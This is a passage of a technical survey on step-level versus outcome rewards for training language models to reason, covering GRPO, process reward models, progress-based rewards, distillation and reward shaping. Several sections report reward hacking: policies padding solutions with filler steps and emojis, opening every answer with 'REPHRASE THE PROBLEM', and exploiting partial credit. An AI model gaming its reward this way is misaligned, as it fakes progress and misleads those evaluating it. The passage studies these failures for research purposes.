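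*DeepSeek-R1* gives no measurements from these attempts and says they don't prove the approach unworkable. The first two problems have since become less serious. SPO and SHAPE split solutions at uncertain tokens without having to define a step, and rollouts or outcome labels can replace human labels. The team's fear of reward hacking had some basis in its own training. In the last reinforcement learning stage, the team used a learned model of people's preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. That model judged general responses, though, not reasoning steps.

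The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search. A value model guided the search, the team trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions it found, and the cycle repeated. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had improved by training its value model in this way. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and when the team capped the number per prefix, the model could get stuck in local optima. A good value model was also hard to train, and its errors affected every step of the search. These obstacles don't rule out tree search in training, since *DeepSearch* (2025) later used it on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSearch* gives each node of the tree its own advantage, and attributes its results to both systematic exploration and this finer-grained credit assignment.

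### What large runs reported in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The developers first used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. Where a program could check the result, the reward came from simple rules or test cases. For other tasks, the policy itself acted as a generative reward model and graded responses against rubrics. Length penalties controlled how long each specialist reasoned. The paper's description of this stage does not mention scoring individual reasoning steps.

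*GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained agents for the previous version of its model, GLM-4.5, with outcome supervision and repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. For GLM-5, the company developed asynchronous algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long interactions.

These runs show that outcome rewards are enough to train strong models. The runs don't include a comparison with step rewards at the same scale, and two Chinese developers may not be representative. DeepSeek also made its final model in a further stage, where the specialists gave feedback on every token.

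### Recovering step rewards from totals

A single number per solution seems to contain much less information than a number per step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the loss is modest. They consider a task in which every step has a true reward, and a fixed dataset of solutions written by some policy π_off. With *process supervision*, the dataset records each step's reward. With *outcome supervision*, it records only the total. Their method finds the step-reward function whose totals best fit the recorded ones:

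r̂ = argmin Σ ( r(τ) − R )²

Here τ is a solution, R is its recorded total reward, and r(τ) is the sum of the rewards that a candidate function r gives to the solution's steps. Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then train on the estimates.

Let H be the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the dataset and |𝓡| the number of candidate functions, one of which is the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

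|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π, π_off) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

J is the policy's expected total true reward, J_r̂ is its expected total estimated reward, and ≲ hides a constant factor. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio between how often π and π_off take a given action in a given state. The error falls with the square root of the amount of data and grows only polynomially with the length of the solutions. If solutions become twice as long and C stays the same, keeping the same bound requires eight times as many solutions.

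This is surprising because wrong step rewards can add up to the right total. If r̂ overrates the plan in the counting problem by 0.5 and underrates the restatement by 0.5, the errors cancel in a solution that contains both, but r̂ gives the wrong total for a policy that plans without restating. To avoid this, it seems the data would have to cover the whole solutions that a new policy writes, which is far more demanding than covering single actions. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions that lead to the same next state. If π_off chooses at random and π always takes the first action, C is only 2, but π writes its one solution 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as π_off does.

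The proof relies on different histories passing through the same state, after which the probabilities of what follows don't depend on the history. If the error accumulated before the state varied between histories, no continuation could cancel all the different errors, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, that error must be nearly constant in each state that π_off visits often. The exceptions are rare under π_off, and C limits how much more often π can reach them.

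In text generation, however, each prefix has only one history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state is the text so far, their coefficient essentially becomes the ratio for whole solutions, which can grow exponentially with length. Worst-case guarantees for process supervision depend on the same coefficient, so the two forms of supervision remain comparable in theory, but neither guarantee is very useful.

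The theorem also adds little for tasks where only the final answer counts. In such a task, the true step rewards are zero until the last step, so both datasets contain the same information. The theorem is more informative when the total is a sum of rewards earned at several steps, such as a point for each correct line. Jia and colleagues treat changes in success rate, a different kind of step reward, in separate theorems on advantages and Q-values.

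The theorem also does not imply that present algorithms learn as fast from outcome rewards as from step-level rewards. It concerns the number of samples needed, assumes a perfect fit over all candidate functions, and ignores polynomial factors that could be large for long solutions. GRPO does not fit a reward function. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, but developers who have to use those algorithms still face the gap.

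The data must also already cover what a good policy would do, whereas a policy in training has to find good solutions by itself. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this second case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm uses only outcome rewards, and the number of samples it needs to find a policy within ε of the best grows as H³/ε² times a measure of how widely the policies' states and actions vary. It generally requires too much computation to be practical, although a simpler version works when transitions are deterministic, as in text. They also constructed a two-step task with a d-dimensional reward function in which a learner that has to explore needs exponentially many samples in d with outcome rewards, but only about d²/ε² with step rewards.

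### Step-level credit inside GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same score, but the net update can still differ between tokens when solutions share text. Suppose four of the eight solutions in the counting example, including both correct ones, open with the same plan, word for word. The plan's tokens receive +1.73 twice and −0.58 twice, for an average of +0.58. A PRM that scored the plan at 0.50, its measured success rate, would produce the same update, since (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.43 is also 0.58.

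*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that when solutions share a prefix, GRPO is exactly equivalent to training with a PRM that scores the prefix by the average outcome of the solutions containing it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over tokens, which is common in practice. In a training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of six solutions, 99.8% of 6,700 groups contained shared prefixes. The shared portion grew as the model's accuracy levelled off.

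A group counts toward the 99.8% as soon as two solutions start with the same token and another starts differently, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Once solutions diverge, every token again receives its solution's full score, even where the solution miscounts. The extra continuations in VinePPO and the tree version of SPO avoid this. The theorem describes the averaging that GRPO already does, so it gives the algorithm no new information.

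Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO. In their example, three of six solutions share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it led to the best solution, and it does so three times over. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks changed as follows:

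| Model | KL penalty | Untrained | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO's largest gain is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training. The weighting that λ-GRPO removes is part of the policy-gradient formula, which weights each prefix by how often the policy generates it. Removing this weighting may help by encouraging exploration, but the updates no longer follow the gradient of the expected reward.

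Sullivan and Koller question whether GRPO needs explicit step rewards at all. Theorem proving in the programming language Lean is a good test because a program checks every *tactic*, a command that carries out one step of a proof, so the step labels need neither people nor a learned model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared GRPO on outcome rewards alone with training on both outcome and tactic rewards. One 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 55.7% to 57.1% on one benchmark and from 17.4% to 18.6% on another. A second prover gained 1.0 and 0.8 points. These gains are consistent but small, about the size of the reported uncertainties. A tactic that Lean accepts may still bring the proof no closer to completion, which could partly explain why the gains are small.

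### Remedies for groups with no correct solution

Shared prefixes don't help when every solution in a group fails, because every average is then zero. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a toy model in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to show why success can be so rare. Reasoning moves among K clusters of about M statements each. Easy steps stay inside a cluster, while hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead to another one. The model spends about 1/M of its time at statements where a hard step is possible, and takes that step with a probability of about ε. If the answer is on the order of K hard steps away, the expected number of steps to reach it is therefore roughly KM/ε.

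This assumes that the model can continue for as long as it needs. With a length limit, success is much less likely. Suppose a solution needs five hard steps and the model completes each within its limit one time in ten. Only one full attempt in 100,000 then receives the outcome reward. A search that could detect when each hard step was completed and continue from there would need about 50 attempts at individual steps.

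That gives dense rewards a large potential advantage, provided that something can detect progress before any solution succeeds. In the toy model, search detects progress without an answer key by identifying moves between clusters. Making unlikely steps more likely would not work, because many unlikely steps stay inside a cluster, and Kim and colleagues prove that local information about the steps is not enough. Real text has no such clean clusters. Prakash and Buvanesh found with their graph puzzle that success rates measured by rollouts can't detect the progress either, so a learned model would have to do it.

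One of several remedies that keep the reward on the final answer is to sample more solutions per problem. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, 45 solutions give a 90% chance of at least one success, but if it solves the problem one time in a thousand, the same chance requires about 2,300. A single success in 2,300 also gives a weak update, since σ in Bay and Yearick's formula is 0.02, compared with 0.33 for one success in eight.

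A more capable starting model also helps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. But size may not be decisive. The paper also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after training, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

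Partial credit for the final result makes it less likely that all scores in a group are equal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared a reward for exact matches with two that also credited overlapping words, using three random seeds for each. After equal amounts of training, the exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when success was measured by exact matches. All three rewards are single scores given at the end, so the result supports graded outcomes, not step rewards. It may not carry over to mathematics, where 46 is as wrong as any other incorrect answer if the correct one is 47. The paper also cites a study of larger models in which word overlap did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving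 answers.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit for code that builds but that the Dafny verifier can't prove correct. The model quickly learned to earn this reward, but according to the paper, the rising reward doesn't necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

A *curriculum* instead changes the problems, starting with easier ones so that the policy gets some answers right. The hard problems are still graded the same way, so there is no new reward to exploit. Mixing in easier problems worked in Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle, but only when those problems required the same skill as the hard ones. The right difficulty changes as the policy improves, so the developer has to keep measuring which problems the policy can sometimes solve.

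### Learning from another model

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The DeepSeek team compared it with outcome rewards by training two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore use distillation instead of outcome or step rewards.

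Fine-tuning shows the student only texts that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the solution and the teacher evaluates each token in it. A common form gives token yₜ the advantage

log [ π_teacher(yₜ | y_<t) / π_student(yₜ | y_<t) ]

If the student gives the miscount a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the miscount receives a reward of −3.4. This penalty is immediate, requires no rollouts or answer key, and applies even if every solution in the group fails. The formula resembles the implicit reward of Yuan and colleagues, with the teacher in place of the trained model and the student in place of the reference model. Because the reward measures agreement with the teacher, it also penalizes a sound step that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

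The teacher can be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model. Having the reference solution in its prompt lets the copy recognize errors that the student can't.

*DeepSeek-V4* replaced a mixed-task reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, which combined more than ten specialist models into the final model, the student. Its developers found that scoring only the tokens the student had sampled gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so they compared the student's and specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. This feedback is dense, but the specialists providing it had learned from rewards for whole responses.

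*Residual Advantage* (2026) compared distillation with outcome rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The outcome-only runs used REINFORCE++, which, like GRPO, needs no value network. The table shows results averaged over three random seeds and three mathematics benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 25.7% | 39.4% |
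| On-policy distillation | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Distillation, then outcome reward | 28.4% | 43.6% |
| Residual Advantage (teacher guidance with outcome reward) | 29.3% | 45.2% |

Distillation alone did better than the outcome reward alone, and both combinations did better still, so the outcome reward added something the teacher's feedback didn't. It should matter more as the student approaches the teacher's level. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going further may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

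## What a step's reward should measure

A step reward can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the policy is to succeed after it, or how much the step changes that likelihood. In the counting problem, the restatement in step 2 is correct and leaves the success rate at 0.50, so these three rules would give it rewards of 1, 0.50 and 0. The miscount in step 3 would get 0, 0.125 and −0.375.

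In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for the third rule, but say the success rate should be that of a different policy from the one being trained. When they wrote, automatically labelled PRMs had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over ORMs, and they suspected that these PRMs were measuring the wrong thing.

### Paying for correctness

Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues the solution, so correctness is a more stable target than a success rate. But labeling correctness requires a convention for steps that follow a mistake. Suppose the counting solution had gone on from the miscount to 33 + 20 − 5 = 48, where the arithmetic is right but the result is wrong. Fan and colleagues use a verifier to check whether each step is valid given the steps before it, so this step could pass. Under a stricter convention, every step that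 builds on an error also counts as incorrect.

Setlur and colleagues object that a reward for correctness can discourage useful exploration, because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer. Such a reward also goes to correct steps that achieve nothing.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) tries to fix the second problem by rewarding only useful steps. A fixed language model reads each solution that reached the right answer and labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. Useful steps get a positive reward, and the other four classes get penalties of different sizes. The answer checker, not the language model, still decides which solutions are correct.

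One of the method's measures is the share of steps that are useful. If three of the five steps in the counting solution count as useful, the share is 0.60. Deleting the restatement raises it to 0.75, as intended. Splitting each useful step in two also raises it to 0.75, unless the judge merges them again.

### A high success rate or a rising one

The argument for rewarding progress starts with Setlur and colleagues' example of beam search, in which the beam holds two prefixes and the model proposes three next steps. One step from the first prefix lowers the success rate by 0.05, and the step from the second prefix raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q-value, the success rate after the step, keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one because the first prefix started with a higher success rate.

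To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a search keeps the two highest-scoring steps. The first prefix has a success rate of 0.50, and its possible next steps lead to 0.55 and 0.45. The second has a success rate of 0.20, and its next step leads to 0.40. Ranking by Q-value keeps both steps from the first prefix. Adding half of each step's progress to its Q-value gives scores of 0.575, 0.425 and 0.50, so the search keeps one step from each prefix.

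This isn't obviously better. If the rates were exact and the search completed each surviving prefix once, independently, keeping the two prefixes with the highest rates would give the best chance of at least one success. Progress can help when continuations of one prefix share the same hidden mistake, when the estimates are noisy, or when further search can build on a newly opened approach. Setlur and colleagues rely mainly on the last case, where the search explores with a beam too small to keep every prefix. They also found that Q-value plus progress predicted the final outcome better than the Q-value alone. Adding progress couldn't improve on the predictions of an exact Q-value, so part of the benefit probably comes from correcting errors in the learned one.

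In training, rewarding the level instead of the change had a more visible effect. When Setlur and colleagues used another policy's Q-values as step rewards, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong policy usually succeeds with or without a rephrasing, so the step earned a high reward without making progress. Subtracting the success rate before the step makes no difference on average over all possible steps, because it acts as a baseline. But with a limited number of samples, training kept reinforcing whatever the model happened to write first, and the model didn't recover.

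Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as rewards can also change which policy is best. In their example, the first of two decisions leads to B or C. The second earns 1 or 0 from B, and 2/3 or 1/2 from C. The Q-values come from a policy μ that goes to B and earns 0, but would earn 1/2 if it went to C. The table shows each route with the better second decision.

| Route | Q-values of the two steps | Sum | Advantages of the two steps | Sum | True reward |
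|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through C | 1/2, 2/3 | 7/6 | 1/2, 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of Q-values goes through C and loses 1/3 of the best possible reward. The sum counts the reward expected from C at the first step, then counts it again at the second step, when the policy obtains it. Advantages avoid this double-counting because each one subtracts the reward already expected after the previous step.

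That subtraction is the idea behind their positive theorem, which holds for the advantage of any policy μ, good or bad. The advantages along a solution add up to the true reward minus μ's value at the start, so for every policy π,

J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

where J_A is the expected sum of μ's advantages. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the same policy maximizes both sides. This is potential-based shaping again, with μ's success rate as the potential and the outcome reward already included in the last step.

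The theorem allows for some error in the learned reward. If that reward differs from μ's advantage by ε (root mean square, over the data), the policy that maximizes it loses at most 2H√C · ε, where H is the number of steps and C is a coverage coefficient much like the one in their theorem on outcome supervision. Like that coefficient, C can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

### Whose progress

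Setlur and colleagues call μ the *prover policy* and give each step the *effective reward*

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π is the success rate of the policy being trained, A^μ is the progress the step makes for the prover, and α is the weight given to progress. They train models called *process advantage verifiers* (PAVs) to predict that progress.

If the prover is the policy itself, progress adds nothing new to the policy gradient. Since A^π = Q^π − V^π, the effective reward becomes

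(1 + α) · Q^π(s, a) − α · V^π(s)

and the second term is a baseline. What remains is the ordinary update, multiplied by 1 + α. VinePPO is a case of this kind.

A weak prover fails from nearly every prefix and a strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, so both give advantages close to zero. One can see this by building stronger provers from the same policy. A best-of-K policy writes K solutions and, with a perfect checker, succeeds if any of them is right, so a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the counting problem, the progress under three such provers is:

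| Step | Policy itself | Best-of-4 | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 Restatement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 Miscount | −0.375 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| 4 Correction | +0.625 | +0.58 | +0.01 |
| 5 Correct answer | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A best-of-4 prover penalizes the miscount more heavily than the policy's own success rate does. With 32 attempts, the prover recovers from almost any mistake, so the penalty disappears.

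A larger K helps on harder problems. A step that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the best-of-4 rate from 0.039 to 0.078, an increase nearly four times as large. Both rates move in the same direction, so the prover mainly gives extra weight to progress where success is rare. It can't help where the success rate is exactly zero, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's graph puzzle, because the best-of-K rate is then zero too.

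Setlur and colleagues describe a good prover as *complementary*: it should distinguish sharply between the steps the policy might take, without ranking them too differently from the policy's own advantages. They support this with a lower bound on the improvement from one small update, which grows with the variance of A^μ across steps. The proof reverses a sign along the way, however, and a direct calculation gives something else. With learning rate η and α = 1, the update multiplies the probability of each step by about 1 + η(A^π + A^μ − the average of A^μ). The improvement is the average of A^π under the new probabilities. Because A^π averages zero under the old ones, this comes to

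improvement ≈ η · ( average of (A^π)² + average of A^π · A^μ )

The outcome reward alone achieves the first term. The prover contributes only the second term, so its distinctions help immediately only where they agree with the policy's own. Any further benefit has to build up over many updates, as the policy starts to write prefixes it would otherwise have abandoned.

A toy experiment shows that such a benefit can be large. A small network wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and earned a reward only if its output contained a hidden five-token sequence. The prover was a program that knew the sequence and continued a partial match with a probability set by a strength parameter. With a prover of strength 10, the network went from a mediocre start to 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only provers with a strength between 8 and 15 helped. The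 values were nearly exact, so the experiment does not include the errors a learned verifier would make.

### The price of crediting each step alone

Jia and colleagues' theorem on the safety of progress rewards assumes that training maximizes their sum over the whole solution. A policy-gradient method that maximizes this sum credits each step with all the progress from that step to the end, so the prover's success rate serves only as a baseline.

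Setlur and colleagues avoid this by holding the distribution of prefixes in their objective fixed at that of the previous policy, so each step gets credit only for its own progress. The choice of prover then affects the result, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In Jia and colleagues' two-step example, suppose a policy already makes the better second decision from both B and C. Its effective reward is 1 + 0 for going to B and 2/3 + α/2 for going to C, so it learns to prefer C, the worse route, whenever α is above 2/3. Setlur and colleagues used α values of 3 and 5 when training Gemma models. The μ in this example is a bad prover because it fails to take advantage of the better route, and Setlur and colleagues chose α by accuracy on held-out problems, which should catch serious damage. But the safety of their method depends on the choice of prover and α, not on the theorem.

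### Results on Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH dataset. They trained 9-billion-parameter PAVs on more than 300,000 prefixes for each policy, measuring success rates from 20 rollouts per prefix. For best-of-K provers, they predicted the policy's own success rate and converted it with the formula above, so they did not need to sample from a separate prover. Only the reward formula changed in those experiments, while the source of the values stayed the same.

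In beam search, the model proposed three next steps for each prefix, and the effective reward decided which to keep. Accuracy was 8–10% higher than with best-of-N selection by an ORM. The search used 1.5 to 5 times less computation according to the paper's abstract, but according to its results section, it used 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest, compared with best-of-128. It used 8 times less than beam search on Q-values alone. Some of the gain in accuracy doesn't require search, since choosing among finished solutions by effective reward gave the 9-billion-parameter model 4% higher accuracy than choosing by the ORM.

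The best-of-4 prover worked best for the 2-billion model at every beam size, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. Among separate models, the best prover varied:

| Policy | Best prover in search | Best prover in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 9B | 2B |
| Gemma 9B | 27B | 2B |
| Gemma 27B | 9B | Not tested |

The 27B model did better with a weaker prover than as its own prover. In training, the 2B model was a better prover than the 9B model for both policies, although each policy overtook the 2B model within a few updates.

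Training started from checkpoints already fine-tuned on correct solutions and used REINFORCE with a learned baseline. PAV training raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, both over 7% more than with outcome rewards alone, and it reached the outcome-only level about six times sooner. The PAV-trained 2B policy also solved more problems when allowed many attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only policy did worse than the model had before it was fine-tuned on correct solutions, perhaps because the policy's solutions had become too alike. The PAV-trained policy also solved substantially more than the outcome-only policy of the hard problems that the earlier model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

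Step rewards produced large gains here, but the setting favoured them. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens, training used batches of 32, and the outcome-only runs did not use GRPO's groups. The comparison is weak evidence about models that write 20,000 tokens per problem.

### Progress as a training label

Later PRMs have labelled steps by progress, usually in a softened form. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels give the same label to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They consider two alternatives: labelling a step as good if its effective reward is positive, or if the ratio of the success rate after the step to the rate before it exceeds a threshold.

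In the counting problem, the miscount has a hard label of 1. With a best-of-4 prover and α = 0.5, its effective reward is negative (0.125 − 0.26). Its ratio is 0.25. Either alternative would therefore normally reject it. In one of Xiong and colleagues' datasets, 70% of the steps counted as good under hard labels. A judge could score well by approving nearly everything, so they discard examples until the two classes are the same size.

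*GenPRM* (2025) treats a good step as one that is both correct and beneficial, and compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it. A strict test that accepted only steps with a ratio above 1 gave unsatisfactory results, so the method uses a looser threshold. Sampling noise is one likely reason the strict test did poorly. With eight rollouts to estimate each rate, a sound step that raises the true rate from 0.50 to 0.55 would fail that test about half the time.

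Progress is therefore easier to use as a numerical reward than as a yes-or-no label. When a step's progress is close to zero, a small error in measuring it barely changes the reward and averages out over many solutions, but the same error can make the label wrong.

### Do values from another policy do harm?

The choice of prover conflicts with the finding, in circulation since the first attempts to reproduce o1, that shaping with another policy's value function is harmful. Later readers drew this conclusion from an open implementation of a generative PRM that Wei Xiong and three co-authors released in 2024. On this view, a success rate measured for one policy isn't a valid reward for another.

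The two findings concern different reward formulas. The warning was about methods that reward each step with its Q-value, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and Xiong and colleagues describe what appears to be the same implementation as one with hard Q-value labels. Setlur and colleagues also saw harm from using another policy's Q-values, in the model that rephrased every problem. Their gains came from rewarding the change in value at each step. So the evidence against using another policy's values is mainly evidence against rewarding the value itself, though a PRM trained on one model's solutions can also misjudge another's.

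Experiments that use differences have had mixed results. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) studied an agent that could collect only 10,000 attempts but had access to a reference policy with a 65% success rate. Adding the reference policy's advantage to the reward made training much more stable. However, the reference values came from 70,000 further attempts, so part of the benefit may come from the extra data.

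In *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019), a student received a reward for increases in a teacher's value function, on top of the true reward. It learned much more slowly than a student that copied the teacher's actions, but faster than one with no teacher. When the teacher was adversarial, all the copying methods failed, but the student rewarded for value increases still learned, as expected from a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

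In *EvIL* (2024), a study of simulated robots, shaping with an estimate of an expert's value function helped training in one task and hindered it in three. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which doesn't guarantee anything about the speed of learning. An expert's values are far above a beginner's, and potentials that high add noise to policy-gradient updates, which may explain the three bad results. Robot control differs from text, so these results may not carry over to reasoning tasks.

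A prover's values are therefore most dangerous when a step's reward is the value itself. If the reward is instead the change in value at each step, the effect depends on how credit is assigned. When the changes are summed over the whole solution, they can only affect how fast the policy learns. When each step is credited with only its own change, they can help or harm learning substantially, depending on how well the prover's progress matches the policy's.

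### Tying step scores to the outcome

The advantage needs a success rate before and after every step. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the link to the outcome into the reward model itself. Their method, *conditional reward modeling* (CRM), treats a solution as something that can fail once. At each step t, the model predicts h(t), the probability that this step enters a state from which the right answer is out of reach, given that no earlier step did. The probability of still being on track is then

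S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

With the logarithm of S(t) as the potential, the reward for a step is the change in it:

r(t) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

If three steps have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69. They sum to −0.90, which is the logarithm of the final S, 0.405. Training on correct solutions pushes the final S towards 1, while training on wrong solutions pushes it towards 0 and also raises the predicted probability that the failure occurred at the labelled first error.

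Zhang, Shan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but CRM is better understood as an ORM whose score splits exactly into steps. The potential of a finished solution is log S(T), where T is the last step, and not zero. When they train without an answer key, the original reward is zero throughout, so log S(T) is the entire reward. One practical benefit of the split is that extra steps can't raise the total, because no reward is positive, whereas summing raw step scores can reward padding.

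Treating failure as final works poorly for solutions that correct their own mistakes. S can only fall, so the correction in the counting problem could not earn any reward. Because that solution ends with the right answer, training would also teach the model that the miscount was harmless.

All the reward models in the comparison were trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. In beam search on MATH500 with 100 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.1% with CRM and 61.1% with the best alternative, but with Llama 3.1 8B, CRM was marginally behind. The next table gives the Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. PQM is a PRM trained to rank steps by Q-value, and PURE uses the lowest future step reward instead of the sum of future step rewards.

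| Step rewards | Without an answer key | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM without an answer key did better than the other methods with one. The table has no run on the answer key alone, but a separate training curve shows CRM roughly level with such a run. Some of the differences amount to very few problems. On AIME 2024, CRM scored 43.3% without the answer key and 33.3% with it, a gap of three problems out of 30.

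Step labels are still needed even when step rewards are linked to the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues retrained CRM without the labels for the first error and used it to choose among solutions to MATH500 problems. With 128 candidates, its accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 38.2%, and the retrained model got worse as the number of candidates grew. Adding labels for a tenth of the wrong solutions brought accuracy back up to 47.6%. An outcome label constrains only the product of the step probabilities, and many ways of assigning blame to the steps give the same product.

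## Training against a learned reward model

A reward model that is good at choosing among finished solutions can still ruin a policy trained on its scores. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only compares solutions the policy would have written anyway. Training makes the policy write more of whatever scores well, including text that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 1, and all others score 0. In best-of-8, the trick turns up on about one problem in 1,250, so it barely affects accuracy. Now suppose the policy trains on the same scores, with a KL penalty of weight β that keeps it close to its starting point. The best policy under this objective multiplies each solution's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, solutions with the trick become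 about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others and make up 69% of all solutions. Pan and colleagues note that a KL penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

### More steps, more reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested what learned scores add when the policy already receives an outcome reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. They trained the process reward model (PRM) on *Math-Shepherd*-style hard labels, based on eight rollouts per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and the PRM added a score between 0 and 1 after every step.

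With greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token, the model answered 24.90% of MATH test problems correctly before training and 30.58% after training on the outcome reward alone. Adding an ORM's score left accuracy almost unchanged at 30.57%, presumably because an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the checker already supplies the true result. Adding the PRM's scores lowered accuracy to 11.16% after one epoch, and later epochs were worse.

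The policy had learned to write many short steps with no content. In one solution, the first five steps only named things to do, such as finding the pattern and solving, but they scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Each later step was a single word or an emoji. The total reward was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

The PRM gave much of this filler low scores, with some steps at 0.12 to 0.20. But the scores are summed, so any positive score adds reward, and 42 filler steps at 0.12 each earn as much as a correct answer. More accurate scores would not remove the incentive to add filler. In the counting problem, ten more restatements would earn 5 even if every score were the exact success rate.

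Some common remedies only delayed or partly addressed the collapse. When Gao and colleagues normalized the PRM's scores as in *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy fell from 29.66% after two epochs to 12.36% after five. They also padded correct solutions and found that a padded solution could still get a higher reward than the original, even with a fixed penalty per step or with the reward divided by length.

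### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to bound the total. Let sₖ be the PRM's score for step k of a solution with K steps. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses reward, so filler with a low score now costs something. *Delta* pays the difference between a step's score and the next one's:

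rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, r_K₋₁ = s_K₋₁, r_K = 0

The last step receives only the outcome reward. The table shows both rules applied to the counting problem, with the exact success rates as scores and a threshold of 0.50. It leaves out the outcome reward.

| Step | Raw score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Plan | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Restatement | 0.50 | 0 | +0.375 |
| 3 Miscount | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
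| 4 Correction | 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 5 Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
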